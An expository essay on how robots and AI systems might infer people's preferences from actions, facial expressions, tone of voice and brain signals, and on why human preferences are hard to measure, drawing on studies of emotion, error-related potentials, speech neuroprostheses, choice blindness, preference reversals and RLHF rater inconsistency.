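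The robot treated each of a person's actions as a choice. If she added the cheese when she could have added the sauce, the robot counted this as evidence that she wanted the cheese on first, and that it should hand over the cheese first as well. This calculation extends the comparison model to more than two options. An action is easier to link to a preference than a smile is, because the other actions she could have taken are known. But the method relies on the assumptions that a person wants the robot to follow the same preferences that guide her own work, and that she usually acts on them.

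In simulation, where this was true by design, combining actions with button presses reduced the average error in the estimated preferences to 0.15, compared with 0.24 for actions alone and 0.25 for button presses alone. With 21 real people, the errors were much larger, at 0.85 for the combination, 0.91 for actions alone and 1.01 for button presses alone, and the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

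Candon and colleagues also calculated that a robot would do something other than what the person preferred 47% of the time if guided by the estimate from buttons alone, 36% with both signals and 33% with actions alone. These figures are too uncertain to show whether adding the buttons to the actions did any harm, but there is no sign that it helped. People's actions may well be the more useful signal in shared tasks, where they are busy and press buttons only occasionally.

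The experiment also made the grounding easier because participants chose a preference from a list, and the experimenter went through examples with them to make sure they understood it. This gave the researchers a correct answer to compare the estimates with, much as the taxi's fares did for Cui and colleagues. People in their own kitchens haven't picked their preferences from a list, and the robot may lack information about which features of the work matter to them, which Candon and colleagues assumed it had.

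### Do expressions reveal emotions?

All of these systems depend on some regular connection between what people feel and what their faces do. Psychologists have argued about that connection since Darwin. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts a famous early study in which people from a community in Papua New Guinea that had no writing showed how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised the emotions with high accuracy. Many psychologists concluded that there are six basic emotions, each with a facial signal that people everywhere share.

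The best-known challenge to this conclusion is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. They accepted that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they concluded that how people express an emotion varies a great deal across cultures, situations and even people in the same situation, and that similar expressions can express different emotions. On this view, a scowl alone is weak evidence that someone is angry.

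Later studies support the sceptics. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 categories of emotion, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and specific expressions. Viewers also judged the same face differently once they knew the scenario. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study conducted in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same facial movements.

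On the other side, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used software to look for expressions in everyday videos, such as videos of weddings and sporting competitions. The dataset contained about 6 million clips from 144 countries, according to Technology Networks' *The 16 Facial Expressions Most Commonly Shared Around the World*. Each kind of expression tended to occur in particular contexts, and these associations were 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. Anwar, writing for the University of California, quotes Keltner as saying that this supports Darwin's theory that expressing emotion in the face is universal.

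The data don't establish that, because the study connects faces with situations, and nobody asked the people in the 6 million YouTube clips how they felt. If a bride smiled through an awful wedding, her expression would still be counted as a smile at a wedding.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* offers stronger evidence for this side because it compares facial reactions with viewers' own reports of what they felt. It covers 45,231 reactions to 2,185 videos, largely from North America, Europe and Japan. The reports varied along 21 dimensions, and facial expressions predicted at least 12 of them. Individuals differed massively in what they felt, and many facial movements differed in strength between Japan and the West but expressed similar feelings. A decoder trained on how broadly Americans smile could therefore misjudge a Japanese user who was just as pleased.

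The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they mostly answer different questions. Cowen and Keltner ask whether expressions and situations go together across many people, and Barrett and her colleagues ask what one face shows about one person. The owner's smile could fit both sets of findings. Across a million clips, a difference between 40% and 20% would be easy to detect, and it might be the same on every continent. But someone who had to guess from a single clip whether the person approved would be right only 60% of the time. A robot in a kitchen also has to judge from a single expression, so the findings of Barrett and her colleagues matter more for this purpose. Cowen and Keltner's findings give the robot a sensible starting estimate, which it would then have to adjust for its owner.

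A third theory holds that faces express parts of a judgement instead of whole emotions. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes this view, in which particular appraisals of an event produce particular facial movements. If raised eyebrows came from judging something to be unexpected, the robot could infer from them that its owner was surprised, but not whether she was pleased. This would suit a robot better in one respect, since it needs to know how she judged an event and has little use for the name of her emotion.

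### Tone of voice

Suppose the robot has a microphone, and the owner says "well done" as the bowl goes into the bin. If she is being sarcastic, she means the opposite. Software that converts her speech into text before interpreting it loses the pitch, loudness and timing that might have revealed the sarcasm.

If she uses the phrase equally often after the robot's successes and its blunders, the words carry no information about her judgement. If a decoder could tell her sincere tone from her sarcastic one 80% of the time, the tone would carry 1 − h(0.2), or about 0.28 bits, eight times as much as her smile. Watching her face as well would add little. If her tone and smile each depend only on whether she approves, together they carry at most 0.31 bits.

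Alan Cowen, who led the study of YouTube clips, later founded Hume AI, a company that trains models on vocal expression. Its voice assistant, released in 2024, takes account of how users speak as well as what they say. Such a system has the same problems as one that reads faces, and it may also be subject to legal limits on emotion recognition. A model trained on listeners' labels learns how a voice sounds to other people, while one trained on speakers' reports of their own feelings learns what they are able and willing to report. A customer who says "that's fine, thanks" in a pleasant voice may be satisfied or may have given up.

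People often recognise sarcasm from the situation, without help from the tone. Someone who says "well done" as a bowl shatters is unlikely to mean it as praise. But to infer this, the listener must already know that the speaker cares about the bowl, which is what the robot is trying to find out. The robot that is 99% sure its owner wants cracked bowls thrown away would take her "well done" as thanks and become even surer.

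## What partial recordings of brain activity reveal

If the owner wore an electrode cap while the robot worked, the cap might pick up a reaction to the bowl that she didn't show in her face or voice. But every existing recording method misses most of the brain's activity. What a decoder can recover depends on which part of that activity the method records, and so far researchers have decoded the commands people send to their muscles far more successfully than their judgements.

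### What each method records

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which signal to each other with brief electrical pulses. *Electroencephalography* (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, often with a few dozen electrodes. A single neuron's signal is far too faint to detect this way, so the electrodes register only large groups of neurons that are active together. The skull also blurs the signal, so each electrode picks up a mixture from many places. Activity deep in the brain hardly registers. But EEG can follow changes from one millisecond to the next.

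*Magnetoencephalography* (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Its timing is as fast as EEG's, and it is less noisy. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on people who were typing. A simple decoder could tell whether the left or right hand had pressed a key 74% of the time with MEG and 64% of the time with EEG. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

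*Functional magnetic resonance imaging* (fMRI) tracks blood flow, because active tissue receives more oxygen-rich blood. The scanner can detect this change anywhere in the brain, even deep inside it. But each point in the image typically covers a cube of tissue two or three millimetres wide, which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If some of them become more active and their neighbours less active, the image may not change. The blood response also takes about five seconds to peak.

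An implanted electrode can record the pulses of individual neurons, but only those next to it. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with 256 electrodes in his brain. If each electrode picked up ten neurons, the implant would record about one neuron in 34 million.

Noise is a further problem for recordings made from outside the skull. The speech-decoding paper *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) describes noise as the bottleneck when a decoder has only one recording of an event, and averaging over repetitions as essential for usable results. Averaging 25 repetitions cuts noise that is independent between repetitions to a fifth. This is possible in a laboratory, where a volunteer can listen to the same word 25 times, but not when the robot throws out the grandmother's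 bowl, because that happens only once.

### From a perceived error to a reward

When people see something go wrong, their EEG often shows a characteristic change for a fraction of a second, called an *error-related potential* (ErrP). People don't produce it on purpose, so it counts as implicit feedback. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used ErrPs to train a simulated robot arm.

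In this method, people first watch a robot that sometimes makes mistakes. The experimenters know which actions were mistakes, so they can match the brain signals to them, much as Cui and colleagues matched the faces they filmed to the taxi's fares. Software cuts the EEG into two-second segments, each aligned with the moment the person sees what the robot did, and labels each one "error" or "no error". A neural network learns from these examples to estimate p, the probability that the person perceived an error.

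The next step turns p into a reward. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used this formula:

total reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

The weight α sets how much the brain signal counts. Suppose α is 0.3 and the bowl goes into the bin. If the decoder gives a 90% probability that the owner perceived an error, the robot loses 0.12 points. At 20%, the robot gains 0.09, and at 50% the reward doesn't change.

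The brain signal is meant to help where the task reward is *sparse*, meaning here that the arm gains points only for completing the whole task and loses points for collisions. An untrained arm almost never completes the task, so the reward provides very little information about which movements bring it closer to doing so. A decoder that gives feedback on every movement could provide that information.

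In the study by Kim, Shin and Lee, the decoders were right 70% to 90% of the time for most people, but barely better than chance for some. If errors and correct actions are equally common, and the decoder misclassifies both equally often, 70% to 90% accuracy provides 0.12 to 0.53 bits per action, compared with 0.035 for the owner's smile. The researchers trained each person's decoder only on data from the other people in the dataset, so the results suggest that brain responses to errors are similar enough for a decoder to work on someone new.

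In practice, though, a competent robot makes few errors, so most alarms are false. Suppose it makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 actions and the decoder is right 80% of the time. The decoder flags 40 of the mistakes, but also 190 of the 950 actions that were fine, so only 17% of its alarms are correct. A robot can still be trained on signals that include many false alarms, but one that stopped at every alarm would interrupt its work 230 times to catch 40 mistakes.

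Even a perfect ErrP decoder would detect only that the person noticed something wrong, and may not show how much the mistake mattered to them. The people in the dataset reacted to robot actions that violated their expectations, so an owner who has come to expect a clumsy robot might show little reaction and still mind its mistakes a great deal.

### What the simulated arm learned

Both teams used the same public EEG recordings of 12 people, who had watched a real robot, not the simulated arm, for a study published in 2019.

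Kim, Shin and Lee trained a robot arm to pick up a can and carry it to a goal without hitting the lemon, cereal box, bottle and bread in its way. In the last third of training, the arm never succeeded with the sparse reward alone. It succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signal, and in 54% with a *dense* reward, a hand-written formula that also scored how closely the arm followed an ideal path.

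Kim, Shin and Jang trained an arm on a similar task for longer and tried five weights for the brain signal:

| Weight α | Success rate | Spread (±) | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sparse reward only) | 0.22 | 0.38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 1.86 |

A success rate can't go below 0 or above 1, so spreads this large mean that the arm usually either mastered the task or failed at it, and the average depends on how many runs went well. The paper reports no significance test and doesn't state how many runs each row includes. If the spread is a standard deviation across independent runs, each condition would need about 62 runs for the gap between 0.22 and 0.37 to reach twice its standard error. With five runs per condition, luck alone could easily produce a gap of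 that size. The 0.37 is also the best of five attempts, so it is probably higher than a weight chosen in advance would have produced.

The same paper has some better evidence. The researchers repeated the training at a weight of 0.3, five times with each of the 12 people's decoders, and the arm learned faster than with the sparse reward in nearly every case. That makes a fluke less likely, although any two decoders shared ten of their eleven training subjects. The claim that the brain signal reduces collisions has much weaker support, since the arm collided more often than the baseline at three of the five weights. At a weight of 0.5 it collided least but also succeeded least. Kim, Shin and Jang interpret this as caution and suggest that it could be useful where safety matters, but it could equally mean that the arm had learned to do very little.

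The improvement may not have come from anyone's judgement. The 12 people had reacted to a different robot, so software had to pair their old recordings with the new arm's movements. Both papers describe the recordings as aligned in time with the simulation, but neither explains how the software decided which recording went with which movement. If it played them back regardless of what the arm did, the brain signal was unrelated to the arm's behaviour. If it picked an "error" recording whenever the arm made a mistake, the software already had a rule for what counted as a mistake, and the arm was learning that rule from a noisy signal. In that case, the studies show that an arm can learn from a signal as unreliable as a decoded ErrP, but not that it learned what any person thought of its movements.

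A simple control would be to train the arm with the same decoder outputs in random order. If the arm did just as well, the benefit would have to come from something other than the content of the signal, such as the extra variation in the reward. Neither paper reports this test. Researchers who decode language do run similar tests. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) replaced the MEG recordings with artificial noise, because a language model can produce plausible sentences even when its input contains no information from the brain.

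The best weight also differed between the two studies. Kim, Shin and Lee tried 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and got their best results with 0.7, whereas in the other study 0.5 was already worse than using no brain signal. The tasks and reward formulas differed, so the results are compatible, but somebody has to tune the weight for each task. The researchers could tune it because the simulation counted successes. A household robot has no such count of how well it has handled its owner's dishes, and if it had one, it would need her brain signals much less.

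### Decoding speech and typing

Brain recordings have worked far better for restoring speech. Card and colleagues used 256 electrodes implanted in the speech motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls the lips, tongue and larynx. The patient was a 45-year-old man. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) had paralysed him and left his speech very hard to understand. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and language models turn the sounds into likely sentences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

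The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Over nearly two years, the man used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without a researcher present and kept a full-time job. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, up from 6.3 words a minute with a mouse that he steered with his head.

The system's accuracy of over 99% comes from a separate task, in which he repeated sentences shown on a screen. He averaged 30.6 words a minute while trying to voice the words. When he only mouthed them, which tired him less, he reached 49.7 words a minute at 96.5% accuracy. In everyday use, he marked 53% of his sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly correct. The remaining 8% or so were wrong.

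Assuming five characters per word and one bit per character, 56 words a minute is about 4.7 bits per second, before deducting for errors. That is roughly half the rate Zheng and Meister calculated for a very fast typist. The participant could also move a cursor by imagining hand movements, at 2.9 bits per second.

*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, a 2023 study of another patient with ALS, suggests why so small a sample of neurons can be enough to decode whole sentences. Neurons related to the different parts of the mouth and throat are mixed together within a small region, so a few electrodes there can pick up information about every part. That patient reached 62 words a minute, but the decoder got 23.8% of the words wrong. The later system was no faster, and most of the progress since then has been in accuracy.

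Such a decoder outputs whatever the person tries to say. If the man tried to say "that's fine, thanks" out of politeness, it would produce those words, and they would be as ambiguous as when anyone else says them. Card and colleagues needed to know whether he was satisfied with each decoded sentence, so they had him choose a rating on the screen rather than trying to read his satisfaction from his brain. The sentences he confirmed as correct then became training data for the decoder, so his evaluations reached it as explicit feedback.

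Decoders may eventually work without attempted movement. News India Times reports on the first participant in a trial of an implant that records from more than 400 electrodes, made by the company Paradromics. The 68-year-old woman gave the researchers marriage advice without moving her lips, by imagining the words "Don't sweat the small stuff". These findings are preliminary and have not been peer reviewed. The implant was also still decoding words that she had chosen and meant to communicate.

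Decoding without surgery is harder. Lévy and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had 35 volunteers briefly memorise sentences and type them while EEG or MEG recorded their brain activity. Their system, Brain2Qwerty, got 32% of the characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. The wrong letters tended to be close to the right ones on the keyboard, which suggests that the system was mainly decoding finger movements.

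Meta released a second version of its brain-to-text system at the end of June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*, nine volunteers typed 22,000 sentences in total while MEG recorded each of them for ten hours. The system got 39% of words wrong on average and 22% wrong for the best participant. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) points out that the scanner fills a room, that the output comes only after the typing session, and that the people who most need such a system can't type.

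The new version uses a large language model to turn noisy signals into sentences. The model reduced the share of wrong words from 55% to 39% but raised the share of wrong characters from 28% to 31%, because it writes a fluent sentence even when the recording contains little information. When one volunteer typed "cars are not allowed on this road", the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". A person who reads her own decoded sentence can spot such a mistake. If a decoder filled in her opinion of a robot's work with what most people would think, the result would look just as plausible, and only she could tell that it was wrong.

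The problem grows as the signal gets weaker. Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, found that decoders work best when they give the language model more weight for imagined speech than for heard speech. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes an unusually large set of recordings from one person, with a vocabulary of five words. Decoders identified the word the person was silently reading 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, using information mostly from the visual part of the brain. When the person said the words inwardly, the decoders did no better than chance.

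### Does the brain hold a readable value signal?

A decoder that did not rely on words would need brain activity that rises and falls with how good an outcome seems to the person. The best-known candidate is in the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (vmPFC), a region low in the front of the brain, behind and above the eyes.

In 2013, Bartra, McGuire and Kable combined the results of 206 fMRI studies. Activity in the vmPFC and in part of the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, increased with how much people valued what they were considering or receiving, whether that was money or another reward such as food. Many neuroscientists take this as a sign that the brain puts very different goods on a common scale, which would be useful to a robot trying to learn what people prefer.

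The region also seems to respond when nobody has asked for an opinion. Lebreton and colleagues reported in 2009 that activity there reflected how much people liked faces, houses and paintings even while they were judging their age. If the same were true of bowls, the activity would reflect how much the owner liked a bowl even while she was busy with something else.

Although value predicts activity in the vmPFC, that activity does not by itself show that a person values something, because the region is also active when people remember events or think about themselves. The grandmother's bowl might prompt the owner to do both, so increased activity, like a smile, could mean that she approves of what the robot is doing or simply that the bowl reminds her of someone.

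Hayden and Niv made a more radical objection in their 2021 paper, *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*. They argue that the brain may not, by default, compute values on a common scale and use them to choose. The orbitofrontal cortex overlaps with the vmPFC and is another favoured location for value signals.

Part of their argument concerns value as economists infer it from choices. If a person's choices are consistent enough, economists can describe her as if she assigned a number to every option and picked the highest. This doesn't show that her brain contains those numbers. A fixed rule such as "keep anything that belonged to family" would make the owner choose the shelf over the bin every time. An observer could fit rewards of 3 and 1 to her choices, even though she had never compared the two options.

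Hayden and Niv also reinterpret the recordings. Things people value highly tend to attract more attention, cause more arousal and prompt more vigorous action, so the activity of neurons that respond to any of these will correlate with value in most experiments. They propose that people and animals instead learn directly which actions to take in which situations. In reinforcement learning, such a system adjusts how likely it is to take each action based on how the last one turned out, and it can learn to choose well without storing what each option is worth.

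Supporters of value signals can reply that the correlations are real and appear in many experiments, whatever their cause, and that people can work out a price when asked for a bid. Hayden and Niv can accept both points, since they reject only the idea that the brain routinely computes values. An engineer might add that a decoder needs only brain activity that correlates with what the person likes, whether or not the brain contains a value.

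That reply works only as long as attention and value go together. A decoder that had learned to detect attention would do well on snacks and paintings, where people look longer at what they like. But it would also report high value when the owner stared in horror at her bowl in the bin. Researchers could check for this by testing a decoder on things that grab attention because they are bad, and on kinds of choices it was not trained on. Without such tests, a high correlation in one task is weak evidence that the decoder would work in a kitchen.

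A brain signal could also accurately record how much a person values something when that evaluation is mistaken. Plassmann and colleagues reported in 2008 that people enjoyed the same wine more when they believed it was expensive, and that activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex rose along with their enjoyment. The output of a decoder trained on this activity would have reflected the believed price as well as the wine.

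Current recording methods don't suit the task either. The vmPFC lies far from most of the scalp, so it is a poor target for EEG, and the speech implants sit in a different part of the brain. Most of the human evidence comes from fMRI, which would require the owner to watch the robot from inside a scanner. The measured response to the bowl would peak about five seconds after the robot let go of it.

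## Why people cannot fully express what they value

A better scanner might help the robot read its owner's thoughts at a given moment more accurately, but those thoughts can be a poor guide to what she values. She may have a view that she can't put into words, or she may be able to state it but be wrong about what caused it. She may have no view on a question until somebody asks, or have a firm preference that she would give up if she thought it over. These problems need different remedies, so it matters which one the robot faces.

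### Views without words

Suppose a robot's owner likes her table laid in a particular way. If the robot shows her photographs of two tables, she picks the same one today and a month later. But when it asks what rule she is following, she can only say that this one looks right. Her consistent choices are good evidence that she has a preference, and the robot lacks only a description of it.

Comparisons work well when people cannot fully express what they value. Lambert points out that people can reliably judge which of two answers is better even when they could not yet write the better one themselves. Christiano and colleagues relied on the same ability to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

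The problem is harder to notice when people have a word for what they value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how people who rate answers for helpfulness may each mean something different by it, such as information, emotional support or something they can act on. Likewise, an owner who tells the robot to be careful might mean slow, quiet or gentle with old things. Asking her again won't expose a misunderstanding, because she means the same thing each time. The robot would have to ask what she means by careful, or show her examples.

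Applying such words also takes a lot of background knowledge. To judge whether an action was helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought her closer to it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses this example and suggests that large language models may have learned the approximate meaning of many such words from text. If so, pretraining should help with this problem more than with the others, because the owner already has a view and the machine only has to recognise it.

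### Wrong reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a store which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

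Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe what causes their judgements but pick a plausible cause, based on general beliefs about what affects such judgements. Another of their experiments supports this well. They gave 152 students an extract from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby, and for some students they removed a passage about the baby's messy crib. Removing it made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact. But 86% of the students who had read the passage said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. The readers' answers therefore probably didn't come from observing how the passage had affected them.

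These experiments don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in daily life. Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but that their own predictions about what would influence participants were no better than the participants' reports. They also expect people to be right when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice. For example, an owner who says she is angry because the robot threw away her grandmother's bowl is probably right.

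*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment by confusing the process of deciding, which a person may be able to observe, with its psychological causes, which she can't. A shopper might report accurately that she compared the fabrics and that the last pair felt best, without knowing why it felt best.

That may defend introspection, but it does little to help a robot that uses its owner's reasons to predict her next choice. Suppose she picks the right-hand one of two mugs and says its handle is more comfortable. If the robot relies on this reason, it will look for more mugs with that handle. But if she picked the mug because of its position, she will pick the other one when the two are swapped. The robot can test this by swapping them and letting her choose again, which is more reliable than asking her again for her reason.

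### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005, the psychologist Petter Johansson and three colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped some of the chosen faces for the rejected ones and asked people to explain their choices. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. Later experiments also found it for moral and political attitudes, although people noticed between a third and a half of those swaps.

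Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of comparisons used to train chat models. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, Wu asked them to explain their choice but showed them the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen. People missed 182 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

One participant was given two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that explained a possible link between the planet Venus and the devil. The page then displayed the other answer, which only called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as "specific and accurate".

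Some participants may have noticed more than they reported. Wu found signs of awareness in 40% of participants, and nine of them described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards even though they had never objected to a swap. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice better than the answer on the screen. Paid workers may also prefer to go along with what looks like a mistake on the website. Some participants may have forgotten which text was which, because they had read two unfamiliar texts once and could no longer see them side by side.

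The experiment casts more doubt on the explanations people write for their choices than on the choices themselves. A developer who trains a model on those explanations may be teaching it reasons that people made up afterwards. The 91% is not an error rate for training labels, because in ordinary labelling nobody swaps the answers and the system records the click before it asks for reasons.

Made-up reasons can have lasting effects, though. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people later favoured faces they wrongly believed they had chosen, and in which reversing people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote. The robot could likewise help create the preference it is trying to learn. If it wrongly told its owner that she had picked the blue plates last week, she might explain why she likes blue and then choose blue plates next time.

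### Preferences that depend on the question

A person can also give two sincere answers that no single ranking fits. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between two bets and later put a price on each bet separately. The three experiments involved 261 male undergraduates. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) quote one of the pairs:

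| Bet | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 97% | $4 | $1 | $3.85 |
| Risky | 31% | $16 | $1.50 | $3.93 |

People who choose a safe bet over a risky one often put a higher price on the risky one. Suppose someone picks the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the risky bet at $6. Even if both were trained correctly, a reward model trained on her choice would rate the safe bet higher, while one trained on her prices would rate the risky bet higher.

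Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by how people work out their answers. To name a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the bet's other features. They don't adjust far enough, so the $16 strongly influences the price. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. On this account, the inconsistency runs mostly in one direction, so the robot couldn't average it out by collecting more prices.

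Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same effect in patrons of a Las Vegas casino, who had more at stake than the students in earlier experiments. The patrons also reversed their preferences between bets that lose money on average. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran their own experiments to test whether poor design or weak incentives had produced the result, and the reversals persisted.

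Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind, instead of recalling one they already had. Their answers can still be useful. If the owner prefers quiet to speed in three out of four situations, the robot can treat that as a weak preference. But it has to distinguish changes in her answers that reflect her reasons, such as a sleeping child, from changes caused by the wording of the question.

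### People who rate AI answers

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) argues that developers should treat labels as survey answers, which depend on how the question is asked, rather than as observations of stable preferences. An earlier review of 95 papers, *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), found that methods for learning from feedback often assume that preferences are stable and universal.

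Ghafouri and colleagues tested the assumption on two existing datasets by looking for people who had rated the same or similar things more than once. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chat models, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the model greeted the user and offered help.

When people in PRISM scored nearly identical exchanges twice, their two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). For the typical rater, the gap was that large in 56% of pairs, so some fairly consistent people with many pairs must have lowered the overall figure. The researchers then examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. In 25, they judged that the person had no real preference because the content gave them nothing to have a preference about. In 14,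 they thought the person had constructed a preference on the spot. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

This classification is partly guesswork, because nobody asked the raters. Someone who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions may be sure that it is fine but not know which number means "fine". She would then have a view but lack the words or numbers to express it. She might show a stable preference if she compared the greeting with a rude one.

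The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful requests to an AI are. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, but rated a similar request for a way to "maximize reactor power output" at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a preference that depends on wording. But the second request may have sounded like ordinary engineering to someone who knows little about reactors. She might have rated both requests at 100 if she had understood them. In that case, she had a settled view about sabotage but lacked information.

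Inconsistent raters also rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Part of this difference could come from the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that removing such raters produces a better reward model.

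Wu tested how much unstable labels matter by training reward models on a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons with some of the labels reversed. Reversing a random 30% made the smaller of two models disagree with the version trained on the original labels on about 20% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% in which the two answers had the closest rewards raised this to 40%. People are least likely to have a settled view on these close pairs. However, someone without a view would pick at random and match the original label about half the time, so reversing every close label overstates the effect.

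### When neither option is better

Sometimes a better question won't produce a ranking, because the person may not have one. Philosophers defend this possibility with the *small-improvement argument*. Suppose the owner's daughter has offers to train as a vet and as a translator, and she has thought hard about both.

1. She doesn't prefer being a vet to being a translator, or the reverse.
2. She prefers being a vet with an extra $500 a year to being a vet without it.
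3. She still doesn't prefer being a vet with the extra $500 to being a translator.
4. If two options are equally good to her, then anything she prefers to one of them she also prefers to the other.

If the two careers were equally good to her, premises 2 and 4 would imply that she prefers the better-paid vet job to translating. This contradicts premise 3, so the careers aren't equally good to her. Her preferences are therefore *incomplete*, meaning that she neither prefers one career to the other nor ranks them as equal.

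Giving each career a single score cannot represent this. For neither career to rank higher, both need the same score, say 70. But then even a slight rise in the vet's score would make that career rank first. An AI adviser that relied on such scores would recommend becoming a vet because of an extra $500 a year.

The usual reply is that the daughter is merely uncertain. Suppose she would rate the vet's life at 70 and the translator's at 74 if she knew herself perfectly, but she can't detect differences smaller than 10 points. The $500 raises the vet's life to 70.1. She would hesitate with or without the $500, as in the argument, even though her true preference was for translating all along. On this view, premises 1 and 3 are true only of the preferences she is aware of.

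Defenders of incompleteness answer that she might spend a year in each job, learn everything there is to know about both, and still find that neither is better and that $500 doesn't decide it. The sceptic can insist that she still doesn't know herself well enough, but this becomes less convincing the more she learns. Her hesitation alone can't settle the dispute, since both sides expect it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with incompleteness and cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that incomplete preferences exist. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

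If the daughter is uncertain, an AI can help her find out more, perhaps by arranging a week with a vet. If her preferences are incomplete, more information won't produce an answer, and the AI should tell her that the decision is hers to make. A feedback screen that forces her to pick an option would hide whether she is uncertain or her preferences are incomplete.

An AI could keep a separate score for each value instead of a single overall score. Suppose being a vet gets 8 for usefulness, 3 for freedom and 5 for pay, and being a translator gets 3, 8 and 5. The AI ranks one career above another only if it scores at least as high on every value and higher on one. The raise lifts the vet's pay score to 6, so the better-paid vet job beats the ordinary one but still doesn't beat translating, as the premises require. The drawback is that no salary would make the vet job beat translating, whereas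 most people would choose it if it paid enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose a model in which people first evaluate the options on each value, then weigh the values against each other as far as they can in that situation, and then decide.

### Preferences people would rather not have

Every evening, the owner clearly asks the robot to bring her phone to the dinner table. She knows why she wants it there, and she would not choose to leave it in the hall, however the robot worded the question. But she wishes she didn't want it there, because she would rather talk to her children.

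The economist Albert Hirschman discussed such preferences about preferences in *Against Parsimony* (1984). Lambert takes his point to mean that preferences may be impossible to measure. That seems too strong, since the owner's actions can reveal her wish. For example, on Sunday she might tell the robot to keep the phone locked away at dinner for the rest of the week. It is harder to establish whether her wish or her craving is closer to her values. A preference about a preference isn't automatically wiser, because the wish could itself be a product of guilt that she would reject on reflection.

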